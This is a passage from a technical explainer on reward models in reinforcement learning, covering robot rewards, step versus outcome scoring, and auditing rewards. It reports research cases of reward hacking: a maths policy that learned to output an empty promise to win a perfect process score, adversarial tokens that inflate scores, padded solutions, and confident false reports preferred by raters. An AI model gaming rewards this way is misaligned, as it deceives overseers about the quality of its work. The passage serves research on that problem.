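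These studies measure success partly by the kind of score used in training, but a higher rubric score does not guarantee better answers. In one case from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

### Reward models for robots

A robot in a simulator can get a dense reward without any human ratings. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) divides tasks into stages that a simple program can recognise. To open a cabinet door, for example, a robot must grasp the handle, pull the door far enough and let it come to rest. The hand-written reward for this task has over 100 lines of code, while for the learned reward the designers wrote two yes-or-no checks: whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough.

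For each stage, a classifier learns to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. A state in stage k has a reward of k + ⅓ tanh(D), where D is the classifier's output and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Rewards in stage 1 are therefore at most 1.33 and rewards in stage 2 at least 1.67, so a later stage always gives a higher reward per step. The learned rewards worked for objects that were absent from their training, and on two of three families of tasks they performed about as well as hand-written ones. The learned reward failed when there was only one stage, so its success depended heavily on how the designer divided the task.

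Outside a simulator, the reward model usually has to judge from video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each finished attempt from 1 to 5. Most robot videos show successes, so they used these to create examples of failure and partial success. They changed the instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, and they cut successful videos short to show partial success. Another model filtered the results, which left about 45,000 training examples.

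On a real robot arm, a success-or-failure reward given by a person raised the success rate from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey, and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. With the learned reward, the robot reached 50% on the monkey and 80% on the drawer. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the drawer is only two trials. With Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, as the judge, the robot reached 10% on the monkey and 45% on the drawer.

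*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) produces a dense reward from video by estimating progress at every frame. It labels successful demonstrations automatically by assuming that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. This is only roughly true, since a robot may spend half a video reaching for an object. Progress in a failed attempt is harder to label, so the model learns from failures by comparing two videos and predicting which one better carries out the instruction. The pairs include a success with a failure, a video with the wrong instruction, and a video with a section played backwards. The full training set has over a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot.

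With this reward, a real robot's success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With a RoboReward model, it reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rates were 70% with this reward and 20% with RoboReward. These results do not isolate the benefit of a dense reward, because both models were also used to detect success and end attempts. The RoboReward model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Part of this reward's advantage therefore came from its model making fewer errors.

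Stage and progress scores, like the judges' preferences in Enduro, are closer to value than to reward. If success ends the attempt, using such a score as the reward at every step can give the agent a reason to stop short of the goal, just as the flat bonus does in the corridor. Potential-based shaping again fixes this.

### Where the labels stop

A reward model returns a number for any input in the right format, including kinds of input that its training data never covered. Lee and colleagues trained one version without the edited failures, so all the failures in its training data came from a single type of robot. On videos of that robot, its average error was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, about the same as the full version's 0.81. Over the whole test, which covered many robots, its error was 1.45 points, compared with 0.85 for the full version, and nothing in its scores showed which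 robots were unfamiliar.

Training a policy makes such gaps matter more, because the policy learns to do whatever scores well. Mu and colleagues also tested an older kind of reward model, which learned only from a fixed set of demonstrations and random attempts. Policies trained on it never succeeded at the tasks, apparently because they found states that the model scored wrongly. Liu and colleagues report that reward models for language also become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes.

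More judgements can fill a gap only if somebody can judge the missing cases. Suppose people rate the coding agent's reports without seeing its logs, and prefer a confident false report to an honest admission of failure 73% of the time. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss would then score the false report about 1 point higher, and ten times as many ratings would only make that estimate more precise. The same problem arose when judges saw a robot hand from one camera angle and approved of it, although it only appeared to grasp the object. An accuracy test that uses the same judges would count both mistakes as correct predictions. The reward model will still score reports and grasps that nobody could assess, even though all its labels come from cases that somebody thought they could assess.

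## Scoring the steps as well as the outcome

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt, and trainers can use its scores alongside the final result or instead of it. This is useful because a judge who cannot assess a finished piece of work can sometimes assess its parts. For example, many people who couldn't mark a long proof at a glance could say whether one line follows from the line before.

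Step scores could bring two benefits. They could improve credit assignment by showing which parts of a long attempt helped, and they could catch bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that needs the area of a circle of radius 2 but uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The area is also 4π, so a check on the answer alone gives full marks.

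### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to score steps is to have people do it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of a model's maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that are valid but misleading or unhelpful. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. A solver who calls the numerator x should reach 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. If the solver writes 5x = 6x − 7 instead, that line is marked negative, and the reward model's training data leave out every line after this first mistake. The full dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

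Repeated continuations replace the people with computation. From the end of each step, the trainer has the policy finish the attempt many times and counts how often the final answer is right. This needs a check on the final answer but no opinion about the steps. Suppose a trainer runs ten continuations from each point in an attempt:

| Point in the attempt | Right answers out of 10 | Estimated chance of success | Score for the step |
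|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0.5 | |
| After step 1 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| After step 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Step 1 helped, step 2 hurt a lot, and step 3 made no difference. Each score is the step's advantage. If the attempt then ends in a wrong answer, the last stretch scores −0.2 and the whole attempt scores −0.5, which is the final result of 0 minus the 0.5 expected at the start. The step scores therefore split the whole attempt's score among its parts without changing the total.

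Ten continuations from each point are too few to make these numbers reliable. The standard error of the difference between 0.5 and 0.7 is about 0.21, so the +0.2 for step 1 could easily be luck. With 100 continuations from each point, the standard error falls to 0.07, but scoring this one short attempt then takes 400 continuations.

A continuation score also differs from a human label because it measures progress for one particular policy. Step 3 could be a valid deduction from the false line in step 2 and still score 0. A stronger policy might notice and correct the mistake in step 2, in which case the score would barely fall. The score can therefore go out of date as the policy learns.

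The remaining source of step scores is a model trained only on outcomes. Its scores for the steps in each attempt must add up to that attempt's known total. If attempts made of steps A and B total 3, and attempts made of A and C total 1, then B must be worth 2 more than C. With many overlapping attempts, the model can work out scores for many steps. But a model trained on outcomes does not automatically produce useful step scores, as Nikulkov's tests on half-finished responses showed.

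A similar shortcut needs no reward model. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents, whose attempts divide naturally into steps at each tool call. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the known right answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The "gap" is the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, and the step's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old gap to the new one. Reducing the gap by 0.1 therefore scores 0.69 if it started at 0.2, but only 0.02 if it started at 5.1.

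These scores telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so an agent gains nothing in total from pointless searches. But a search that only lists links may score nothing, while opening the right link gets all the credit. TRACE therefore passes some credit back from the next few steps, so the scores no longer cancel exactly. Combined with an outcome reward, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the search test BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2 to 35.6. The baseline is the untrained model, so the gain does not show how much the step scores contributed.

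### The early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school maths in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. According to Lightman and colleagues, both led to similar performance on final answers, but process supervision reduced the number of right answers that rested on wrong reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger comparison with a stronger model, many more labels and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each test problem, a reward model chose one, and a program checked its final answer. The outcome reward model predicted whether a solution's answer was right. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied those probabilities to score the solution. This method tends to favour short solutions. If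 every step has a probability of 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a 20-step solution scores 0.36.

The process model's choices were right on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The researchers also tested both models on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The process model got 72.9% right and the outcome model 63.8%, a gap of about 21 questions. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. On the 45 calculus questions, the outcome model got 68.9% right, less than the 80.0% from taking the most common answer.

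The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process model's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly. The researchers estimated that choosing such solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. To compare the methods fairly, they trained smaller models on identical solutions and used the large process model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels still did clearly better, even when the large model also supplied the outcome labels and so could mark down a right answer with faulty reasoning. Labels that show where a mistake occurred therefore seem to help in their own right.

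None of this involved reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the scores, so it could not learn to exploit them. The process model's lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased, up to 1,860, so its scores remained useful under a fair amount of selection. But choosing among ordinary solutions is a much milder test of a reward model than training a policy to maximize its score.

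*DeepSeek-R1*, whose main model learned to reason from an outcome reward, lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned process model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole procedure. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits the OpenAI results.

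These are engineers' reasons for a decision rather than results from a controlled comparison, and how strong they are depends on the task. An agent's tool calls clearly separate its steps. In written reasoning, though, trainers often treat every new line as a step, so a policy can change its number of steps by changing its line breaks. The objection about reward hacking has the most evidence.

### Whether the outcome already contains the information

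Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the difference in information between an outcome score and a list of step scores is smaller than it seems. They imagine two records of the same attempts, one with the true reward for every step and the other with only each attempt's total. Their method fits step scores to the totals, as in the example with steps A, B and C, and then treats the fitted scores as the true ones.

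Errors in the step scores can cancel out. A model could score one step 1 point too high and another 1 point too low and still get the right total for every recorded attempt that includes both. A new policy that takes only the first step would then get a reward it had not earned. How often this happens depends on coverage, meaning how much of what the new policy does also appears in the recorded attempts.

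Let C be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|estimated return − true return| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the horizon (the number of steps in an attempt), n is the number of recorded attempts, and |R| is the number of candidate reward models. The symbol ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the bound. If C stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and offsetting that takes eight times as many attempts.

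C measures coverage of individual states and actions. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 presses of a red or blue button, the state records only how many presses have happened, and the recorded policy chose each color with probability 1/2. A new policy that always presses red does so twice as often as the recorded policy at every step, so C is 2. However, the full sequence of 20 reds is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as likely under the new policy. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from totals requires coverage of whole sequences, which can become exponentially harder as attempts get longer. The proof shows that coverage of individual states and actions is enough.

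This works because many different beginnings lead to the same state, and many different endings follow from it. If the model scores one beginning too high and one ending masks the error, the error will show up with other endings from that state. Large errors before or after a state therefore cannot go undetected if the recorded policy visits that state often.

According to this result, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. But a polynomial factor can still be large. If attempts have 100 steps, the factor H^(3/2) is 1,000.

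The proof also assumes that the attempts exist before training starts, that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right, and that the data cover the policies the learner might choose. A more cautious algorithm only needs the data to cover the best policy. The result concerns how much data a learner needs, not how long a policy would take to find its first success.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. Their state is the entire text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early token never reach the same state again. If the state in the button example listed every earlier press, C would rise from 2 to 1,048,576. Jia and colleagues note this problem with language models when discussing a method that trains them directly on preferences, and say that their bound helps more in settings such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same state.

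The theorem is also limited by its assumption that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Under this assumption, the student who wrongly uses the circumference formula but gets the right answer, 4π, loses no reward overall. A person who marks the formula as wrong adds information that checking answers cannot provide, however many are checked. The theorem therefore applies to credit assignment and doesn't address whether step labels are useful for checking reasoning.

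### Changes in value, not raw values

Jia and colleagues also show why the reward for a step should be the change in the estimated chance of success rather than the estimate itself. In their counterexample, an agent goes through a left or right door and then presses a good or bad button. Behind the left door, the good button gives a reward of 1 and the bad one 0. Behind the right door, the rewards are 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to go left and press the good button.

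Suppose the trainer estimates values with a poor policy that goes left and always presses the bad button. Going left then has a value of 0, and going right has a value of 1/2. The table shows the result of using those estimates as rewards.

| Plan | True reward | Sum of raw values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, good button | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right door, good button | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

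With raw values, the agent prefers the right door and loses a third of the available reward. Adding up the raw values counts the same future reward twice, once when the agent goes through the door and again when it presses the button. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in, so the sums match the true rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that exact advantages preserve the best policy no matter which policy the trainer uses to estimate them, even one as poor as the policy here.

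Raw values would also reward padding. In the attempt whose chance of success started at 0.5 and then went to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the rewards would add up to 1.1, even though the attempt will probably fail. Each extra step that leaves the chance at 0.2 would add another 0.2, but its advantage is zero. As with potential-based shaping, advantages help only if the training algorithm credits each step separately.

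### Which steps a checker can see

In agent tasks, designers can sometimes score steps with a program instead of a learned model. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for a shop. A program compares the final database with the correct one. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and record the exchange. Only the last of these changes the database. Successful attempts took five to eight tool calls, and in 98% of attempts a single step accounted for all of the measurable progress.

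The researchers collected one batch of attempts and used it to update separate copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward. They then scored each copy on new tasks by the share of necessary database changes it got right.

| Reward used in the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.522 |
| Binary: the final database is right or wrong | 0.484 |
| Graded: share of changes right, with equal credit for every step | 0.563 |
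| Graded, with credit concentrated on "progress" steps | 0.510 |
| Graded, with the same concentration on random steps | 0.513 |

The graded reward worked better than the binary one, probably because it could give different scores to failed attempts. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers concentrated the credit on the steps that had visibly changed the database. The share of tasks completed in full likewise was 36.7% before training, 40.3% after training with evenly spread credit and 34.0% after training with concentrated credit.

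Crediting random steps did about as well as crediting the "progress" steps. The random version had four runs and the others had five. On the same four runs, the "progress" version averaged 0.499. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from crediting too few steps, whichever ones they are. The look-ups receive no credit, although the agent could not record the exchange without them. The researchers recommend the random version as a standard control for any claim that a method works by finding the right steps.

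The comparison covers only one update per model. This keeps it fair, because after one update each model would produce different attempts to learn from, but it doesn't show what hundreds of updates would do. The scores are also noisy. Retesting the same trained models changed individual scores by as much as 0.16, so scores are only worth comparing within one round of testing.

The versions also differed in total credit, because even spreading gave every step the attempt's full advantage, while the concentrated versions divided one advantage among a few steps. A cap on the size of each update made up for some of this difference. A second experiment gave stronger evidence that how widely credit is spread matters, because it held the total credit fixed. It used a different model and a different set of tool-use tasks, with 20 runs per condition. Putting all the credit on one step lowered the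 success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over every step. Spreading it over about three steps lowered the rate by 1.7 points, and spreading it over all the tool calls made no clear difference.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem is common, because a program that checks for changes cannot detect whether a look-up was useful. In an artificial task, concentrated credit beat even credit only when the checker could score about 80% of the necessary steps. They could not reproduce this crossover with a real model. Concentrated credit did no better than even credit, even with extra labels for the look-ups.

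The result is evidence against step scores that miss most of the necessary work, but it does not test a learned process model. Estimating each step's value from continuations could credit the look-ups, since an agent that has found the right order is more likely to complete the exchange. The estimates would have to be accurate enough to do better than spreading the outcome reward evenly across the steps, which ordinary group comparison already does without extra computation.

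### When the step score becomes the reward

A process model that covers every step can still score the steps wrongly. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems with step scores as its only reward. They tried two widely used process models. The one from Skywork estimates the chance of success, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. The one from the Qwen family is designed to find the first mistake, and they used its lowest step score.

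With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. A reward model that scores text by detecting mistakes doesn't penalize that sentence, because it contains none.

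The researchers then measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style. Training raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When another model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Little of the remaining 57% can reflect better solutions, because accuracy had barely changed.

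A reward model that resists one kind of attack can still fail when a policy trains on it. A search for 100 meaningless tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution lifted it from 0.24 to 0.95 on the small Skywork model. The same search failed on the Qwen model, but Qwen collapsed faster than Skywork when a policy trained on it.

These experiments used a small policy that could solve almost none of the problems, and the reward didn't include a check on the answer. They are strong evidence against using these two models as the whole reward. They provide less evidence about combining step scores with an outcome reward, which is how most trainers would use them.

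Wang and colleagues combined them by rewarding an attempt only if its answer was right and a judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, found the derivation sound. An empty promise to solve the problem therefore earns no reward. Although the reward depends on the derivation, it is still a single score at the end of the attempt, so it doesn't help with credit assignment.

| Average over seven tests | Answer check only | Answer and derivation check |
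|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 37.12% | 41.70% |
| 14-billion-parameter model | 43.15% | 47.07% |

The larger model improved on six of the seven tests. On the 2024 AIME, it went from 28.85% to 37.14%. But on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, it fell from 41.26% to 31.60%, while the smaller model improved. Wang and colleagues do not explain this drop, which is larger than any of the gains. An average across the seven tests would hide it.

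The improvement is surprising given how much the judge misses. PRIME is a benchmark for such judges, made of 2,530 answers that experts marked for both result and reasoning. When an answer reached the right result through flawed reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B detected the flaw only 45.92% of the time. It would probably do better on ordinary answers, because Wang and colleagues kept only answers on which this same model had given inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts. Judges with higher benchmark scores also produced better policies, which is encouraging, but the comparison covered only five judges.

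Right answers with faulty reasoning are common enough to matter. They made up 17% of all responses in Wang and colleagues' initial sample. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the right answers of a 7-billion-parameter maths model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of them.

### Using step scores to choose the training data

Ye and colleagues keep the answer check as the only reward and use step scores to decide which attempts to train on. Their method, PROF, generates more attempts than it needs and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It keeps the right answers with the highest average step scores, along with wrong answers chosen either at random or for having the lowest step scores. Where possible, it keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that the group comparison includes both.

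They compared this with ordinary outcome training and with a blended reward, which adds the average step score to the outcome score. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Training | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Step scores blended into the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| Step scores filter the right answers | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
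| Step scores filter right and wrong answers | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Blending did worse on every model than using no step scores. The policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of steps that scored well, which raised the average score. Filtering the correct answers helped every model, though by less than a percentage point on the larger Qwen. Filtering both correct and incorrect answers gave the best result on that model but the second worst on Llama. The main process model came from the Qwen family, so its scores may have been less reliable for Llama's solutions.

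The two process models in this study came from the same Qwen and Skywork releases that Tiwari and colleagues had tested. A filter built on the small Skywork model still brought the 7-billion-parameter policy to 51.0%, so the scores were good enough to sort attempts even though they were useless as the whole reward and harmful as part of it. With a filter, a wrong answer can never earn a positive reward, however well its steps score. The policy may still drift towards a style that the process model scores highly, but only among solutions that reach the right answer.

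The filter is only modestly better than chance at detecting flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, 8% of the outcome-trained policy's right answers had reasoning that a language model judged to be flawed, compared with 6% for the filtered policy. Generating and scoring the surplus attempts takes extra computation, but the filter still performed better when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget.

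This kind of filter doesn't help with problems the policy never solves, because there are no right answers to choose from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores for those problems. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the method trains on the outcome as usual. If every attempt fails, it gives each step the sum of the scores from that step onwards and compares those sums across the group. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in MATH and 83% of those in a harder collection. Agrawal and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy by about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters.

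The method relies most on step scores where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that a process model's scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder problems. Comparing steps within a group helps somewhat, because a phrase that raises every sum by the same amount has no effect. But if step scores run from 0 to 1, the sums also grow with the number of steps still to come. A failed attempt with eight steps that each score 0.5 starts with a sum of 4, while one with four such steps starts with 2, so the method can favour the longer attempt.

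## Testing a reward before training on it

A designer could have caught several of the failures described so far without training anything. In the five-cell corridor, for example, adding up the rewards shows that the flat bonus makes pacing worth more than reaching the goal. Such checks take minutes, while a training run can take days, so it makes sense to do them before any tests that need training.

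### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

The designer of a hand-written reward can test it by describing two attempts that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculating the total reward for each. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards they could analyse this way, seven gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

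One of those six comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car moves entirely into the other lane, and 0.00002 if a collision wrecks the car. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the totals are:

| | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
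| Speed gained | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |

A collision penalty of 502 would make the crash score lower than staying parked, but the designer must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the car should drive only if it can cover at least 100,000 km per crash. The reward is about 1 per metre, so the penalty must be about 100 million to cancel the reward for driving that far.

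Knox and colleagues turn this into a general test by finding the ratio of successes to crashes at which driving scores the same on average as staying put. In one reward for crossing a junction, a successful turn totals 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Driving and waiting score the same at about five successful turns per crash, or a crash every 110 metres on such short routes. The researchers roughly estimate from US accident figures that none of the nine rewards required the car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

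A very large crash penalty could teach an untrained policy never to move, because it would crash on most early attempts. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves. Either way, the final reward should reflect the risk people would accept.

Comparing total rewards can also expose subtler loopholes. If a trained policy does something odd, the designer can write down its trajectory, change only the odd part, and add up the rewards for both versions. If the odd version scores higher, the reward encourages that behaviour. The designer can find other mistakes by reading the list of reward terms. A driving reward may leave out passenger comfort, or count the same damage twice by penalising both the collision and the repair bill.

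*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) makes the comparison more systematic with a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. The person compares distributions of trajectories (the range of things a policy might do) instead of single attempts. According to the paper, the metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

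Designers often write a reward by hand through trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. All eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues used some version of this method. The method can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the problem in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

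One such reward gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Agents trained with the DDQN algorithm were fed for an average of 232,055 steps over 5,000 training episodes, or about a million steps. Agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, averaged 107. The researchers picked this reward for its large gap, so luck probably exaggerated the difference. In 30 further runs, DDQN agents averaged about 139,000 steps and A2C agents about 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

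The researchers ranked 107 rewards by how well they worked with each of four algorithms, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, so a reward's rank with one algorithm was a poor guide to its rank with another. Changing only the discount or the learning rate had a similar effect. Across 5,196 rewards, the correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12.

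These scores count every step of training, so a reward can score badly because the agent learns slowly or because it learns the wrong behavior. Booth and colleagues tested for the second problem separately, with rewards written by 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The world is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy for any reward. For 53% of the rewards, that policy was wrong in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the two were close together, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite corners.

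The usual cause was confusing reward with value. In the study, 83% of participants described scoring each situation by how good it was, and only 30% considered how the scores would add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty because it was a fairly good situation, but the best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A designer can guard against both problems by testing the reward with a second algorithm, different settings and a changed layout, and by solving a small version of the task exactly. The plain sparse reward is also worth testing first. It was the best of all 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms in Booth and colleagues' comparison. Nearly all the participants added intermediate rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn without them.

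### How accurate a reward model is, and on what

A learned reward model has no short formula to check, so testing usually starts with its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs of responses in which it scores the better one higher. Accuracy averaged over many kinds of pairs can hide a serious weakness on one kind.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested eight open reward models on 967 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. More than half the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, a language model rewrote a lawyer-approved answer to include one flaw, such as an unsupported claim of authority. The rewrite kept the original's length and structure, so a reward model couldn't pick the good answer by its length.

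The eight models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74.2%, but only 21.4% on pairs where the other answer had its caveats removed. A policy trained on it would probably learn to leave caveats out. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 82.8% and a 20-billion-parameter one 79.9%, so size did not reliably predict accuracy.

The researchers also repaired the models without retraining them. The reward models in this test turn a response into a long list of numbers, multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. The method finds pairs of responses that the model ranks wrongly and averages the differences between their lists, which gives a direction from good answers to flawed ones. It then changes the weights so that moving in that direction no longer raises the score. The researchers changed the weights further for every model,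 so that moving in that direction lowered the score.

This raised accuracy by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted. On other kinds, five models improved and three got slightly worse. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the repaired models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would hold up during training, when the policy may find new weaknesses.

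### Why an accurate model can still teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a given prompt, it is:

Var = average of (r(y) − r̄)²

Here y is a response sampled from the policy, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the average score of such responses. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. Suppose the policy gives four responses to a prompt, all equally likely, and two reward models score them:

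| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Response 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Response 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Response 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.13 |

Model A ranks every pair correctly, but it scores every response close to the average, so training on it barely changes the policy. Model B puts one pair in the wrong order but clearly separates the best response from the worst.

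Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the reward variance. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy. The variance under model B is 1,040 times as large, so the minimum time for model A is about ten times as long. The bound guarantees that training is slow when variance is low, but not that high variance makes training fast or improves the true objective.

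The reward variance is measured only over responses the policy is likely to give. A reward model that can tell excellent essays from good ones may give nearly the same score to everything a weak policy writes. This is the same problem as when every attempt in a group fails, except that the essay scores differ slightly.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models. They used a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward. They varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy, and also made a perfectly accurate model by compressing the scores of the true reward into a narrower range. The table shows four of the six reward models.

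| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned models worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because it comes from only six models, one of them deliberately built to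 be accurate but slow to raise the true reward.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and in some cases fell, an effect called overoptimisation. Reward models that were accurate on other responses but not on the policy's own also tended to cause reward hacking.

A designer should therefore sample several responses to each prompt from the policy to be trained, and measure both accuracy and variance on them. Measuring variance needs no human labels, but the reward models' scores must first be put on the same scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance. The bound applies most directly to training that uses unnormalized scores. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores like the one in model A, but it would also magnify any noise in them. Razin and colleagues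 report that the practical conclusions of their theory also held in experiments with GRPO.

### Auditing a verifier against a known answer

Researchers usually can't measure exactly how far a verifier departs from the true objective, because they can't compute that objective. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute it. Rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role, how they signed in and any past violations. A language model then explains the decision in two to four sentences, and the reward measures whether the explanation cites the features that mattered.

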